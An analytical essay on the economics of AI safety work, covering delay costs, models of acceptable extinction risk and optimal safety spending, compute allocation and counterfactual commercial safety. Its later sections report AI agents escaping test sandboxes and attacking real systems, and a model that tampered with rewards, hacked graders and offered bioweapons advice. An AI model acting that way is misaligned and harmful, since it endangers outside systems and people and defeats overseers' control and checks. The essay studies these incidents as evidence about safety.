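Delay counts against only the safety work that causes it. Finding a better way to detect deception in a model may delay nothing, and some safety work may even speed AI up. If a company can test a model while engineers are still improving it, or let outside evaluators work alongside its staff, the delay may be close to zero. A moratorium, a speed limit or a compulsory wait before release is meant to cause delay. Amodei proposes legislation of both kinds, with embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI can improve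 itself.

Judging safety measures together can hide the fact that one of them does more harm than good. Suppose research that causes no delay raises the chance of a good future from 80 to 83 percent, and a three-year slowdown raises it further to 85 percent. If a good future is worth 100 units, minus 1 for each year of delay, the whole package has an expected value of 0.85 × 97, or 82.45 units. That is more than the 80 units expected without any safety work, so the package seems worthwhile. But the research alone would give 83 units, so adding the slowdown lowers the expected value by 0.55 units.

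The harm from a delay also depends on which AI systems a safety measure slows. A commenter on *The costs of caution* argued that if the dangerous systems are large language models and the most useful medical AI is something else, society can be careful with language models without holding back medical AI, but conceded that a language model might one day automate medical research. Amodei's hopes for medicine depend on AI that can do most of a scientist's work, so limits on the most capable systems would probably delay some of the cures he expects. Even then, a year's delay in AI would delay cures by a full year only if nothing else is holding them up. If regulators already have more drug candidates than they can process, patients would face a shorter delay.

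Anthropic's own first step is a promise that, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. At 1 percent a year, delaying the good future by the full 14 days would lose only about 0.03 units in the running example, so raising the chance of success by 0.03 percentage points would make up for that loss. The actual delay could be shorter, because the promise still lets Anthropic sell the model or use it for medical research during those two weeks.

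## How the size of AI's benefits affects what safety is worth

Safety work is worth more when AI's benefits are larger, even if it doesn't create those benefits. In the running example, safety work raises the chance of the good future from 80 to 85 percent. If that future were worth 200 units instead of 100, the same five percentage points would be worth 10 units instead of 5, even though the work was the same. The researchers still couldn't take credit for the other 160 units of expected value, because AI development would have produced those without safety work.

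The value added by safety work is the change in the chance of success multiplied by the gap between success and catastrophe, so it grows with the upside. A larger upside also makes delay worse. If a year of delay loses 1 percent of the good future's value, doubling that value from 100 to 200 units would double the loss from 1 unit to 2, so the longest delay that safety work could justify would still be 5.9 years. Work that brought the good future forward would also double in value. A larger upside therefore strengthens the case for safety work over causes unrelated to AI, but not over capability work.

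Nobody knows how large AI's benefits will be, and using an average in the formula can understate the value of safety work. Jones (2023) points out in *The A.I. Dilemma* that AI seems most likely to threaten human existence in the cases where it could greatly raise living standards. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In one, AI is modest, and a good future worth 20 units is certain. In the other, AI is powerful, the good future is worth 180 units, and safety work cuts the risk of catastrophe from 40 to 30 percent. On average, the good future is worth 100 units and safety work cuts the risk from 20 to 15 percent, as in the running example. Using these averages, safety work adds 5 units. But it actually adds nothing in the first case and 18 units in the second, so its expected contribution is 9 units.

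Larger benefits also justify taking bigger risks. Development is better than a world without advanced AI if the chance of success is above 10 percent. If the good future were worth 200, a chance above 5 percent would be enough. Larger benefits are therefore a reason both to accept more risk and to spend more on reducing it. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, has written a paper on each of these points.

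### What risk is worth taking

*The AI Dilemma* (Jones, 2024) asks when society should continue rapid AI progress and when it should stop. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI will be built and asks how much to spend on making it safer. In the running example, the first question concerns AI's net value of 75 units, and the second concerns the 5 units that safety work adds.

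The 2023 working-paper version of *The AI Dilemma* contains a simple model of the first question. Each year of using advanced AI raises everyone's consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of ending humanity. Society should keep using it as long as

yearly risk × value of a year of life ≤ yearly growth,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of what a person consumes in a year. Jones puts a year of life at about $250,000 for an average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so the multiple is about 6. The yearly cost of the risk is then 1 percent times 6, or 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain. But as people get richer, each year of life becomes worth more to them compared with further growth. Society should stop when the multiple reaches 10.

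How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion. A coefficient of 1, known as log utility, means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. With a higher coefficient, each doubling adds less than the one before.

| Coefficient of risk aversion | Years of using AI | Consumption multiplied by | Total risk of extinction accepted |
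|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 | 55 | 33 percent |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4 percent |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2 percent |

With log utility, the multiple rises slowly. Consumption has to grow 55-fold to raise it from 6 to 10, which takes 40 years at 10 percent annual growth. If the extinction risk is 1 percent a year, humanity has only a 67 percent chance of surviving that long.

With a coefficient of 2, wellbeing has a ceiling. In Jones's units, a person's wellbeing is 7 − 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption and today's level is 1. An average American today has 6 of a possible 7 units, so infinite wealth would add only one more. Even if AI could deliver infinite wealth tomorrow, and consumption would otherwise stay at today's level forever, it would be worth accepting at most a 1 in 7 chance of extinction to get that wealth.

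The yearly risk matters just as much. If it were 2 percent instead of 1, its cost would be 12 percent of consumption, more than the 10 percent gain, and society should stop at once regardless of its risk aversion. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", so the model is more useful for showing what the answer depends on than for estimating it.

People may accept a much larger risk from AI if it also helps them live longer. In slides from August 2025, Jones considers a single gamble in which AI either kills everyone or raises growth to 10 percent a year. People with log utility would accept a 33 percent risk, and people with a coefficient of 2 or 3 would accept 2 percent or less. But if AI also cut death rates in half, even people with a coefficient of 3 would accept a risk of about 25 percent. A comfortable person gains little from a third iPhone (Jones's example) but a lot from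 extra years of life. Dying of cancer and dying in an AI catastrophe are also equally bad for the person who dies, so someone who cares only about their own survival can add the two risks together.

The multiplier depends on what the benefits consist of. If people's wellbeing has a ceiling, a forecast that AI will make everyone 50 times richer adds little to the value of safety work in rich countries, while a forecast that it will cure most diseases adds much more. Poor people are further from the ceiling, so wealth matters more to them, and Jones expects them to be more willing to take risks to get it.

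### What to spend on reducing the risk

In the 2025 paper, a typical person divides an income *y* between consumption *c* and spending *x* on safety. After a period of about ten years, AI either kills everyone, with probability δ(*x*), or everyone goes on to live the rest of their lives. The person chooses *x* to maximise

u(*c*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*,

where u(*c*) is wellbeing now, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts that value because it lies in the future. Jones derives the best level of spending as follows:

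1. At the best level, another dollar does as much good spent on safety as on consumption. This means u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β*V*, where the left side is the wellbeing from another dollar of consumption, and −δ′(*x*) is the fall in risk from another dollar of safety.
2. Multiply both sides by *x* and divide them by u′(*c*) × *c*. The left side becomes *x*/*c*, the ratio of safety spending to consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this ratio is *s*/(1 − *s*).
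3. Multiply and divide the right side by δ(*x*), which separates it into three factors.

The result is

*s*/(1 − *s*) = [−δ′(*x*)*x*/δ(*x*)] × δ(*x*) × [β*V*/(u′(*c*)*c*)],

or, in words, effectiveness × risk × value of life. Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent.

Jones illustrates the formula with rough numbers. He thinks it plausible that 1 percent more spending would cut the risk by at least 0.01 percent of its size, which makes effectiveness 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1 percent. American government agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is around 180 times the $56,000 that an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying the three gives

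0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%.

Jones concludes that it "could be optimal" to spend at least 1.8 percent of GDP on reducing the risk. In a January 2025 draft, Jones wrote "likely optimal". The more cautious wording is better because the effectiveness figure is a guess, and doubling or halving it doubles or halves the answer.

The full model replaces that guess with assumptions about how much spending reduces the risk. In the baseline, the risk without any spending is 1 percent, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75 percent. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. The table shows the latest full version's results when one assumption changes at a time.

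| Change from the baseline | Best yearly spending, as a share of GDP |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8 percent |
| Risk without spending is 0.5 percent | 8.3 percent |
| Risk without spending is 2 percent | 23.2 percent |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9 percent |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2 percent |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 percent |
| A life is worth $15 million | 20.2 percent |
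| Society also counts one future generation | 29.5 percent |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with randomly chosen assumptions, including risks between 0 and 2 percent. The best yearly spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in 65.1 percent of the runs and zero in 33.1 percent. Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. Either changing the baseline's initial risk to 0.1 percent or making money a fifth as effective brings the best spending to zero.

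People would have a reason to pay for safety even if AI gave them nothing, because a catastrophe would take away the lives they already have. The baseline uses the ordinary $10 million value of a life, which Jones calls conservative because it leaves out anything AI might add. If AI raised the value of the rest of a person's life from $10 million to $15 million, safety would be worth 50 percent more, but optimal spending would rise only from 15.8 to 20.2 percent, because each extra dollar buys less safety than the last.

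In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make a similar argument about catastrophes in general. They reject basing government policy on the value of all future generations, since this would justify extreme sacrifices by people alive now. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes than governments do.

### A mismatch of years and decades

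Jones's baseline result fails a simple cost-benefit check. By his own estimate, removing all of the removable part of the risk is worth 60 percent of one year's GDP. The policy he recommends costs 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, or 158 percent of one year's GDP, and removes only two-thirds of that part, so it costs about four times what the risk reduction is worth.

The model appears to mix units, because it expresses safety spending as a share of ten years' income but the value of life in single years of consumption. The value of life should also be expressed in ten-year units, which would make the figure a tenth as large. Jones does spread the cost correctly in the paper's introduction, where avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, or roughly 5 percent of income a year over two decades.

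In the model, the risk and the value of life matter only through their product, so halving either gives 8.3 percent in the table. Dividing the value of life by ten has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. With consistent units, a 1 percent risk therefore justifies no spending, the same as the model gives for a 0.1 percent risk, while a 5 percent risk justifies 8.3 percent of GDP a year and a 10 percent risk justifies 15.8 percent.

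Jones's broader conclusion can still hold after this correction. He cites Katja Grace's survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. Somebody who accepts those estimates, and the baseline's assumptions about how effective safety spending is, should still favour very large spending. Somebody who thinks the risk is 1 percent would favour it only if they consider safety spending more effective than the baseline assumes, or count future generations heavily. The simulations have the same mismatch, so their average of 8.1 percent is too high for the risks they cover.

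The rough estimate of 1.8 percent needs the same adjustment. Spread over a decade, it comes to about 0.18 percent of GDP a year, or roughly $50 billion in the United States. Jones says in his slides that about $100 billion, a third of 1 percent of GDP, is straightforward to justify. In the abstract of the published book chapter, he keeps the stronger claim that at least 1 percent a year can be justified in most of the cases he considered.

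One reader of *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (3 OOMs is a factor of 1,000), an EA Forum post about Jones's paper, asked how much risk reduction each dollar buys. The reader pointed out that many people in the field accuse one another of making the risk worse, and worried that spending $100 billion a year might do more harm than good. Jones's model can't represent this possibility, because his simulations let the effectiveness of spending range from zero to almost complete success but never let spending raise the risk.

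### Paying for certainty

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2026) consider both of Jones's questions from the perspective of an imaginary planner who wants the best for humanity. They ask how high a probability of AI catastrophe (informally, "p(doom)") the planner would accept in exchange for faster growth, and how much the planner would pay to reduce it to zero.

In Growiec and Prettner's account, the largest benefits and the extinction risk both come from AI taking over the important decisions in the economy. While people make those decisions, their slowness limits growth. If AI takes over and permanently shares people's goals, the result is what they call "cornucopia". If its goals differ from people's, or later drift away and nobody can correct them, people go extinct or permanently lose control. If AI never takes over, neither explosive growth nor this kind of catastrophe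 happens.

On this account, safety work that gives a ruling AI the right goals leads to cornucopia when it succeeds, while work that keeps people in charge leads to a safer but poorer world. An analyst who accepts this account and multiplies every reduction in risk by the value of cornucopia would overstate the value of work that keeps people in charge.

Growiec and Prettner's answers depend on whether wellbeing has a ceiling. They think a realistic level of risk aversion implies that it does, in which case the planner would pay a great deal to prevent extinction. If some risk were unavoidable, the planner might prefer not to develop the technology at all. Without a ceiling, the gains from abundance can outweigh the risk, but the planner would still pay a remarkable amount to reduce it. Growiec and Prettner suspect that the few political leaders and company heads who will probably make the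 decision are unusually willing to take risks, so the case without a ceiling may better describe what those leaders would choose.

A simplified version of the model shows how the two questions can have different answers. Suppose people consume 20 times what they need to survive and value each future year 2 percent less than the one before. Consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year without an AI takeover (Growiec and Prettner's figure) and by 20 percent a year after a successful one (at the low end of the range they discuss). If the takeover fails, everyone dies immediately.

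| What the planner would choose | Log utility | Risk aversion of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest extinction risk worth accepting for AI | 70 percent | 2.2 percent |
| Share of consumption worth giving up forever to remove a 1 percent risk | 12 percent | 69 percent |
| Share worth giving up forever to reduce that risk by a quarter | 3 percent | 36 percent |

The first row is the risk below which the planner would develop AI. The second row applies when nobody can stop development. With log utility, extra consumption stays valuable, so the planner takes large risks to get it and is reluctant to give it up. With risk aversion of 2, people's utility is already close to its upper limit, and extra consumption adds so little that the planner would trade most of it for safety. The planner would trade less if AI's benefits were smaller. If consumption grew by only 1.75 percent a year, removing the same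 1 percent risk would be worth 27 percent of consumption instead of 69 percent.

So the upside can raise what society would pay for safety even when it hardly makes life better, because rich people can give up a lot of money with little loss of wellbeing. The value of safety work then rises a great deal in money but barely changes in wellbeing, whereas the multiplier in the running example makes safety work worth more units of value.

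The 69 percent is what the planner in Growiec and Prettner's model would pay to bring p(doom) *down to zero*. No research programme can offer that certainty, so the figure shouldn't be used as a safety budget. In the running example, certainty would be worth 20 units, but the available safety work removes a quarter of the risk and is worth 5. The third row is closer to that example, but the planner still knows in advance that the work will succeed. A funder also has to allow for research that fails.

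### Who gives up computing power

The discussion so far has treated the cost of safety as money. An AI company also has to decide how to use its chips, because a chip running safety experiments can't serve customers or train a stronger model at the same time. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) studies this choice in a model where a regulator tries to minimize the risk of catastrophe.

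At full speed, the company in Gan's model gives 50 percent of its computing power to capability research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers. It starts with AI that can automate software engineering and takes 18 months to reach AI that beats top human experts at almost everything. The chance of catastrophe along the way is 75 percent. The regulator can move computing power into safety research, subject to two limits. In the main version, customers can lose at most the equivalent of 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no stage of development can be delayed by more than 12 months.

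If customers supply the extra computing power, safety research can have 14.8 percent throughout without delaying AI, and the risk falls to 57.7 percent. Doing more of the safety research early lowers the risk further, to 51.0 percent, because its results can then protect against more of the later danger.

The regulator can also take the computing power from capability research. This gives safety researchers more time, but customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that capability research will free up once the AI is finished. The more a finished AI would do for customers, the more they lose from this delay. Gan calculates that taking computing power from customers does less harm than taking it from capability research if customers will get more than 63.5 percent of all computing power after development ends. Below that share, capability research should contribute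 too.

In this part of the model, the larger the benefit from finishing AI, the more value is lost by making it safe in a way that delays it. The larger benefit doesn't make safety research more effective. The conclusion also depends on how the company initially divides its computing power. In Anthropic's accounts for 2026, at least 73 percent of spending on computing power is for uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing capability research would lose less value than taking computing power from customers, even if customers could use all the computing power that finishing AI would free.

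#### How safety got credit for better service

An appendix to Gan's paper shows how a wrong assumption about the finished AI can produce a large false benefit from safety work. The assumption is that when development ends, customers go back to receiving 45 percent of computing power, although capability research no longer needs its 50 percent. The error then arises in five steps:

1. The full-speed company finishes in month 18. From then on, it serves customers with only 45 percent of its computing power.
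2. The regulator makes another company go slower. In the first half of development, this company puts 34 percent of its computing power into safety research. It then cuts capability research to 2 percent, gives customers 93 percent, and finishes in month 27.6.
3. The early safety research costs customers 21.8 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months. This is nearly twice what the regulator allows.
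4. After month 18, the slowed company starts to make up for the loss. Its AI is less capable, but it serves customers with about twice as much computing power as the finished one. Just before it finishes, its service is worth 1.44 times as much. By then customers have recovered 10.3 percentage points of their loss, which brings the total down to the permitted 11.5 percent.
5. Because the delay appears to pay for itself, the regulator can afford far more safety research. The risk falls to 38.6 percent, 19 percentage points below the 57.7 percent that customers could achieve by funding safety research at a constant rate.

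Gan calls this gain spurious. The full-speed company could also have given its spare computing power to customers once it finished, without adding to the risk. If it does, the slowed company no longer provides a better service. If customers can't use the spare computing power, the extra service in step 4 is worth nothing. In both cases, the early safety research breaks the regulator's limit.

The 19-point gap somewhat overstates the error because it is the difference between a plan that changes over time and one that doesn't. Even without the false assumption, customers can get the risk down to 51.0 percent if the company does more of its safety research early. The false assumption accounts for the remaining 12 points or so.

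An analyst could make the same mistake in the running example by valuing the good future at 100 units with safety work but only 90 without it, on the assumption that a rushed company would leave its chips idle after finishing. Safety work would then appear to add 85 − 72 = 13 units instead of 5. The other 8 come from the assumption about chips, and the company could gain them without any safety work by using the chips.

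Gan's figure of 75 percent for the risk at full speed comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, so Gan's percentages shouldn't be read as forecasts. If that risk were 25 percent instead, early safety research paid for by customers would reduce it to about 14 percent. The comparison between the two sources of computing power would stay the same, because changing the starting risk scales the danger equally for both.

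Gan also assumes the effect of safety research, setting it so that a 12-month pause at the start of the period would cut the risk from 75 to 40 percent. If the pause cut the risk only to 50 percent, the best plan paid for by customers would leave a risk of 58 percent instead of 51. If the pause cut it to 30 percent, the plan would leave 43 percent. Gan acknowledges in a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides.

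## How much safety would be supplied anyway

In the running example, safety work adds 5 units compared with a world where nobody does any. That world is hard to imagine, because customers won't pay for an assistant that ignores their instructions or deletes their files. Companies would therefore do some safety work even if every charity and government lost interest. A donor needs a baseline that includes this commercial work and everything other donors will fund.

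Suppose companies would raise the chance of the good future from 80 to 84 percent by doing only the safety work that pays for itself. Suppose charities, universities and governments then add one more percentage point through 100 equal grants, whose combined effect grows with the square root of their number, so each grant achieves less than the one before.

| What is missing in the default | Chance of a good future without it | Value added |
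|---|---|---|
| All safety work | 80 percent | 5 |
| All safety work beyond what companies fund for commercial reasons | 84 percent | 1 |
| One of the 100 outside grants | 84.995 percent | 0.005 |

The relevant figure is 5 units for someone asking whether safety work makes any difference at all, 1 unit for a government deciding whether to support outside work as a whole, and 0.005 units for a donor considering one more grant. A donor who pays for 1 percent of the outside work might claim 1 percent of the 5 units, or 0.05, which is ten times too much. The claim is too high by a factor of 5 because companies would have supplied 4 of the 5 units anyway, and by another factor of 2 because the last grant achieves only half as much as the average one. If another funder would have made the same grant, the donor's grant adds nothing, just as the world loses nothing when one of two interchangeable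 labs drops out.

The 84 percent has to allow for how companies would react if the outside work stopped. Suppose companies' own work currently contributes 3 points and outside work contributes 2. If the outsiders stopped and companies did nothing more, the chance of the good future would fall to 83 percent. If companies replaced half of the lost work, it would fall only to 84. So

value of outside work = its direct effect × (1 − share that companies would replace).

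### Safety that pays for itself

Some effective altruists think that companies would replace nearly all of certain kinds of outside work. Their argument has four steps:

1. Safety work protects a company's brand and prevents harm that could lead to lawsuits or regulation.
2. The company funds safety work until another dollar spent on it earns no more than another dollar spent on capability work.
3. If an outsider supplies similar safety work for free, the company's next dollar of safety spending earns less than before, and capability work becomes the better investment.
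4. The company moves money from safety to capability until the two returns are equal again.

Suppose a company spends $100 million on safety and $900 million on capability, and would split any budget in the same proportions. A charity then gives it $20 million worth of safety research of a kind it would have paid for. With $1.02 billion of research in total, the company wants $102 million of it to be safety and $918 million to be capability, so it cuts its own safety spending to $82 million and moves the other $18 million to capability. The charity's $20 million has therefore added $2 million of safety work and $18 million of capability work, just as a cash gift would have. If the charity publishes the research, other companies can make the same cut.

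The argument applies to careers too. An altruist who takes a safety job that the company would have filled anyway adds little through the job itself. If the company would have had to pay more for someone equally good, the altruist also saves the company money that it can spend on capability.

People who make this argument still think safety jobs at AI companies can be useful. Someone who worries about catastrophe may do the job better than the company requires, and may object to a quick fix that hides a problem by making the model deceptive. Some companies may also spend more on safety than their commercial interests justify. Companies have little commercial reason to fund ambitious alignment research that would help only with much more powerful systems, or methods for verifying that countries comply with an AI treaty. If the charity in the example had spent its $20 million on treaty verification,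 the company would have had no spending of its own on that work to cut.

The same distinction helps clarify the disagreement over what the safety movement has achieved. Sceptics say that companies would have developed interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, without encouragement, because customers don't want a black box. Defenders point to independent testing organisations, government safety institutes and training programmes for researchers, many of which depended on people willing to work for less pay. The sceptics' argument is weaker against independent testing, since a company gains less from a tester who might embarrass it. But the existence of these organisations doesn't show how much they have reduced the risk.

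Another objection is that commercial incentives reward the safety that customers, courts and regulators can see. A company is penalised for a model's bad behaviour only when somebody notices it. Companies may also miss problems they look for. After its models broke into real computer systems in 2026, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. Some critics go further and argue that companies' safety teams improve their employers' reputation for safety more than they improve safety, which weakens the pressure for stricter limits. If commercial safety work would raise the chance of the good future to only 81 percent, while making it look like 84, outside work would add 4 units instead of 1.

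### Failures that prompt more effort

Outside work can also lose value by preventing failures that would have alarmed people. When an AI system visibly goes wrong, companies, governments and the public worry more and put more effort into safety. That effort reduces failures, so people relax and the effort declines again. An outside project that prevents a visible failure therefore also prevents the extra safety effort the failure would have prompted. This can happen even if no company would have funded the project.

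Suppose outside work adds 1 unit of value before counting its effect on warning signs. The work also lowers the chance of an alarming but survivable failure from 60 to 40 percent, and such a failure would prompt enough new effort to raise the chance of the good future by 4 points. Making the failure 20 points less likely therefore loses an expected 0.8 points, or 0.8 units, so the outside work adds only 0.2 units. If the reaction to a failure would have raised the chance of the good future by more than 5 points, the outside work would do harm overall. This calculation leaves out the damage from the failure itself, which would count in favor of the outside work.

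AI failures do not reliably prompt the right amount of safety work. If early problems go unnoticed, the first visible failure may be a large one, and governments may underreact or overreact. Effort also settles at the level that *seems* adequate, which could be far too low if AI systems learn to hide their misbehaviour. Once an AI system is able to take over, the next failure may be a catastrophe that leaves nobody to respond.

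A failure that could serve as a warning might instead be the catastrophe itself, which limits how much anyone should welcome one. Suppose the chance of a good future is 85 percent without the failure and 89 percent if people survive it and react. The failure then improves the odds only if the chance that it is the catastrophe is below about 4.5 percent (0.04/0.89).

### The Hugging Face breach

The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 had escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began searching its own test records. It found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems, because an outside testing environment had an internet connection it wasn't supposed to have.

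Anthropic paused some of its testing and training after the breach, but much of its safety work in 2026 came before it (Anthropic, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026).

| When | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|
| February | Undid three days of training after a model showed signs of earning rewards without doing its tasks properly |
| April | Froze changes to its main training environments for about a month, and flagged over 10 percent of them for repair |
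| April to early summer | Moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy |
| After the July breach | Paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and briefly its own |
| After the July breach | Paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks and added a monitor that blocks attempts to escape |

The pauses were a response to the breach, but the engineers' move was not. Although Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) mentions the two together, the move began in early April, and most of the teams had met the conditions for returning to their usual work by early summer. Anthropic told Axios that it paused training to allow time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed environments where models run. OpenAI also added monitoring tools, which according to Fortune (2026)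 are designed to alert safety staff within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour and to trigger a pause if staff can't resolve the alert in that time.

These responses are good evidence that a visible failure prompts more safety effort, including at a competitor. If better safety work had kept OpenAI's agents in their sandbox, Anthropic might have taken longer to discover its own incidents. US Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to Anthropic that nothing in the company's account suggested its systems would ever have caught those incidents.

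The letter also supports the objection that the reaction may come too late. Anthropic's earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months, which is a quarter to a half of the 6 to 12 months within which Amodei fears a swarm could take over much of the internet. The company reacted quickly once it knew where to look, but the amount of safety supplied anyway also depends on how long a failure stays hidden.

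The April work shows that a company will sometimes invest in safety before a public disaster, but not why. Anthropic said, among other reasons, that its Mythos model had become a target for well-resourced attackers and that its defences were no longer adequate for its use of autonomous agents. Any company would want to protect such a valuable product, but a company worried about catastrophe would do much the same thing. If the default is that companies do only what is profitable, it includes the commercial motive but not the worry about catastrophe.

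Outsiders also influence what companies do. In August, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests. Anthropic plans to have METR, an independent evaluator, review the incidents. Without this scrutiny, companies might do less safety work, not more as the replacement argument implies. If they then reached 83 percent instead of 84, outside effort would add 2 units instead of 1.

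Anthropic came close to observing a default directly when it trained a model on 80 environments where models had cheated or could have cheated, to see what would happen without its usual checks. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems, tampered with its own rewards and was willing to give advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. It behaved worse than the same model before this training and worse than several of Anthropic's public models.

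The experiment is good evidence that checking training environments matters. It probably exaggerates the effect of skipping the checks, since a company's flawed environments would normally be mixed with far more sound ones. It also can't show who has to pay for the checks. A model that cheats on its tasks is a poor product, so a company might well fund this work for commercial reasons. If it did, an outside grant for the same work would add little.

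### Six percent of research computing power

Anthropic has estimated that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety. Gan reports that the estimate covers a single week in 2026 and relies on "best-effort labels". A week when a large training run started or finished could give a very different figure. The estimate also excludes computing power used outside research, such as for serving customers, so safety's share of the company's total is smaller. If research used half of the total, for example, safety's share would be 3 percent.

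Gan mentions two figures that seem much larger than Anthropic's 6 percent. In 2023, OpenAI promised to use 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to align superintelligence over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 6 percent, because the first is a share of a fixed stock of computing power and the second is a share of spending. Both are also targets, whereas Anthropic was estimating what it had done.

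The estimate describes a company that already has outside researchers to learn from, regulators to worry about and employees who care about catastrophe. The default is what the share would be without some of these influences. It might be 3 percent if outside pressure is raising the current share, or 7 percent if the company is leaving some work to others. One week's figure isn't enough to tell which. A series of figures from before and after a large new grant programme, or a change in the law, would be better evidence.

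Computing power is also a poor guide to how much safety a company produces. In Gan's model, half of what a company learns about safety comes from work that needs no dedicated computing power, such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the computing power that safety research receives. Doubling safety's share of computing power from 5 to 10 percent therefore raises the rate of learning by about a fifth (½ × (√2 − 1)), and cutting the share to zero would still leave half the learning. If three-quarters of the learning needed no dedicated computing power, doubling the share would add only about a tenth. These proportions are assumptions, but they show how a company could supply a lot of safety by default with little computing power, and how a large increase in that computing power could add little safety.

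Some of the most expensive safety measures wouldn't appear in the 6 percent. Moving 150 engineers costs salaries and delays new products. Gan also notes that Anthropic has told investors it sometimes delays a release, or limits who can use a new model at first, so that safety measures can keep up. No rule sets how much computing power a company must devote to safety. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed an accord with the White House that commits them to monitoring and outside audits but sets no such minimum, so each company still chooses its own level.

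Publications offer another rough measure. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses a language model to sort the titles of companies' research into safety, capabilities and other topics, then estimates how safety's share changes over time. It warns that comparing Google DeepMind with OpenAI and Anthropic is difficult, because adding a paper to an index is different from putting a post on the company's front page. A bigger problem for estimating the default is that companies have good commercial reasons to publicise safety research and keep their best capability methods secret, so safety's share of publications is probably larger than its share of the work.

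### Research that AI systems may do

In a few years, AI might do some of the safety research that nobody would otherwise fund today. If AI systems have a 70 percent chance of producing a result before anyone needs it, producing it now is worth only 30 percent of its full value, plus whatever people gain from having it early.

This discount often comes up in arguments about s-risks, which are risks of suffering on an enormous scale. Some people consider research on them far less useful than alignment research, because aligned AI could do it later, and because there is little hope of shaping the future if alignment fails. *Claims about counterfactual value of interventions given AI assistance should be consistent* objects that the same discount should apply to alignment. Handing alignment research to AI was the main plan of OpenAI's alignment team and part of Anthropic's plan. The essay describes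 two claims that would make this feasible:

- Aligning models on tasks that people can evaluate isn't very hard, and companies would do it anyway to make the models useful.
- Models that only make predictions, and don't pursue goals of their own, could help with the harder tasks while posing little risk of a takeover.

If both are true, AI will make much of today's alignment research obsolete too.

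Suppose an alignment project is worth 10 units and a project on s-risks is worth 6, before any discount for the chance that AI would do the work anyway. If that chance is 70 percent for each project, discounting both leaves 3 units and 1.8, so the alignment project is still about 1.7 times as valuable. Discounting only the s-risk project leaves 10 and 1.8, which makes the alignment project look about 5.6 times as valuable. A fair comparison would also discount the work of a laboratory that looks for malaria drugs by the chance that AI would do it in time.

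The discount can be applied consistently with different percentages for different kinds of work. People need to solve at least part of the alignment problem before they can trust AI with the rest, whereas s-risk research could more easily wait until then. If AI had only a 50 percent chance of doing the alignment project in time, that project would keep 5 units, 2.8 times as much as the other project. The essay accepts that alignment research is probably more likely to make a difference, but argues that people exaggerate the gap.

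It also gives three reasons for people to do some of the research now. People need practice to recognise good work and to provide examples for training AI researchers. Working on a problem shows how hard it is, which helps people decide whether to oppose building certain systems at all. And if each generation of AI helps to align the next, early mistakes could spread to all the later ones. All three reasons apply to s-risks as well as to alignment.

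Recent evidence that AI can do alignment research is encouraging but limited. In a 2026 experiment, Anthropic had Claude develop methods for correcting alignment failures, with good results. But the failures were narrower than those in real products, and Anthropic didn't test whether the improvements would last through extensive further training on other tasks. Anthropic also notes that some failures are too rare or too new for any benchmark to measure. The discount should therefore be larger for problems people already know how to measure than for those they haven't noticed yet. An AI doing this research could also learn to satisfy the measure without solving the problem, as OpenAI's agents tried to do by hacking their grader.

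Some safety work is hard to hand over to AI. The essay's example is easing the race between AI companies, which has to happen while the race is still on. Of the 1 unit that outside work adds, 0.8 might come from research and 0.2 from easing the race. If the research had a 70 percent chance of being done by AI in time, its discounted value would be 0.24 units, while the work on the race would still be worth 0.2. The research would then be worth 1.2 times as much as the work on the race, down from four times as much before the discount.

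## Whether safety work can be told apart from capability work

In the calculations so far, safety work and capability work have been separate activities, so an analyst could remove either one without changing the other. Some work, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), is hard to classify as one or the other. RLHF trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. Safety researchers developed it as a step towards controlling more powerful systems, and it also helped companies turn language models into products.

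### From safety project to product

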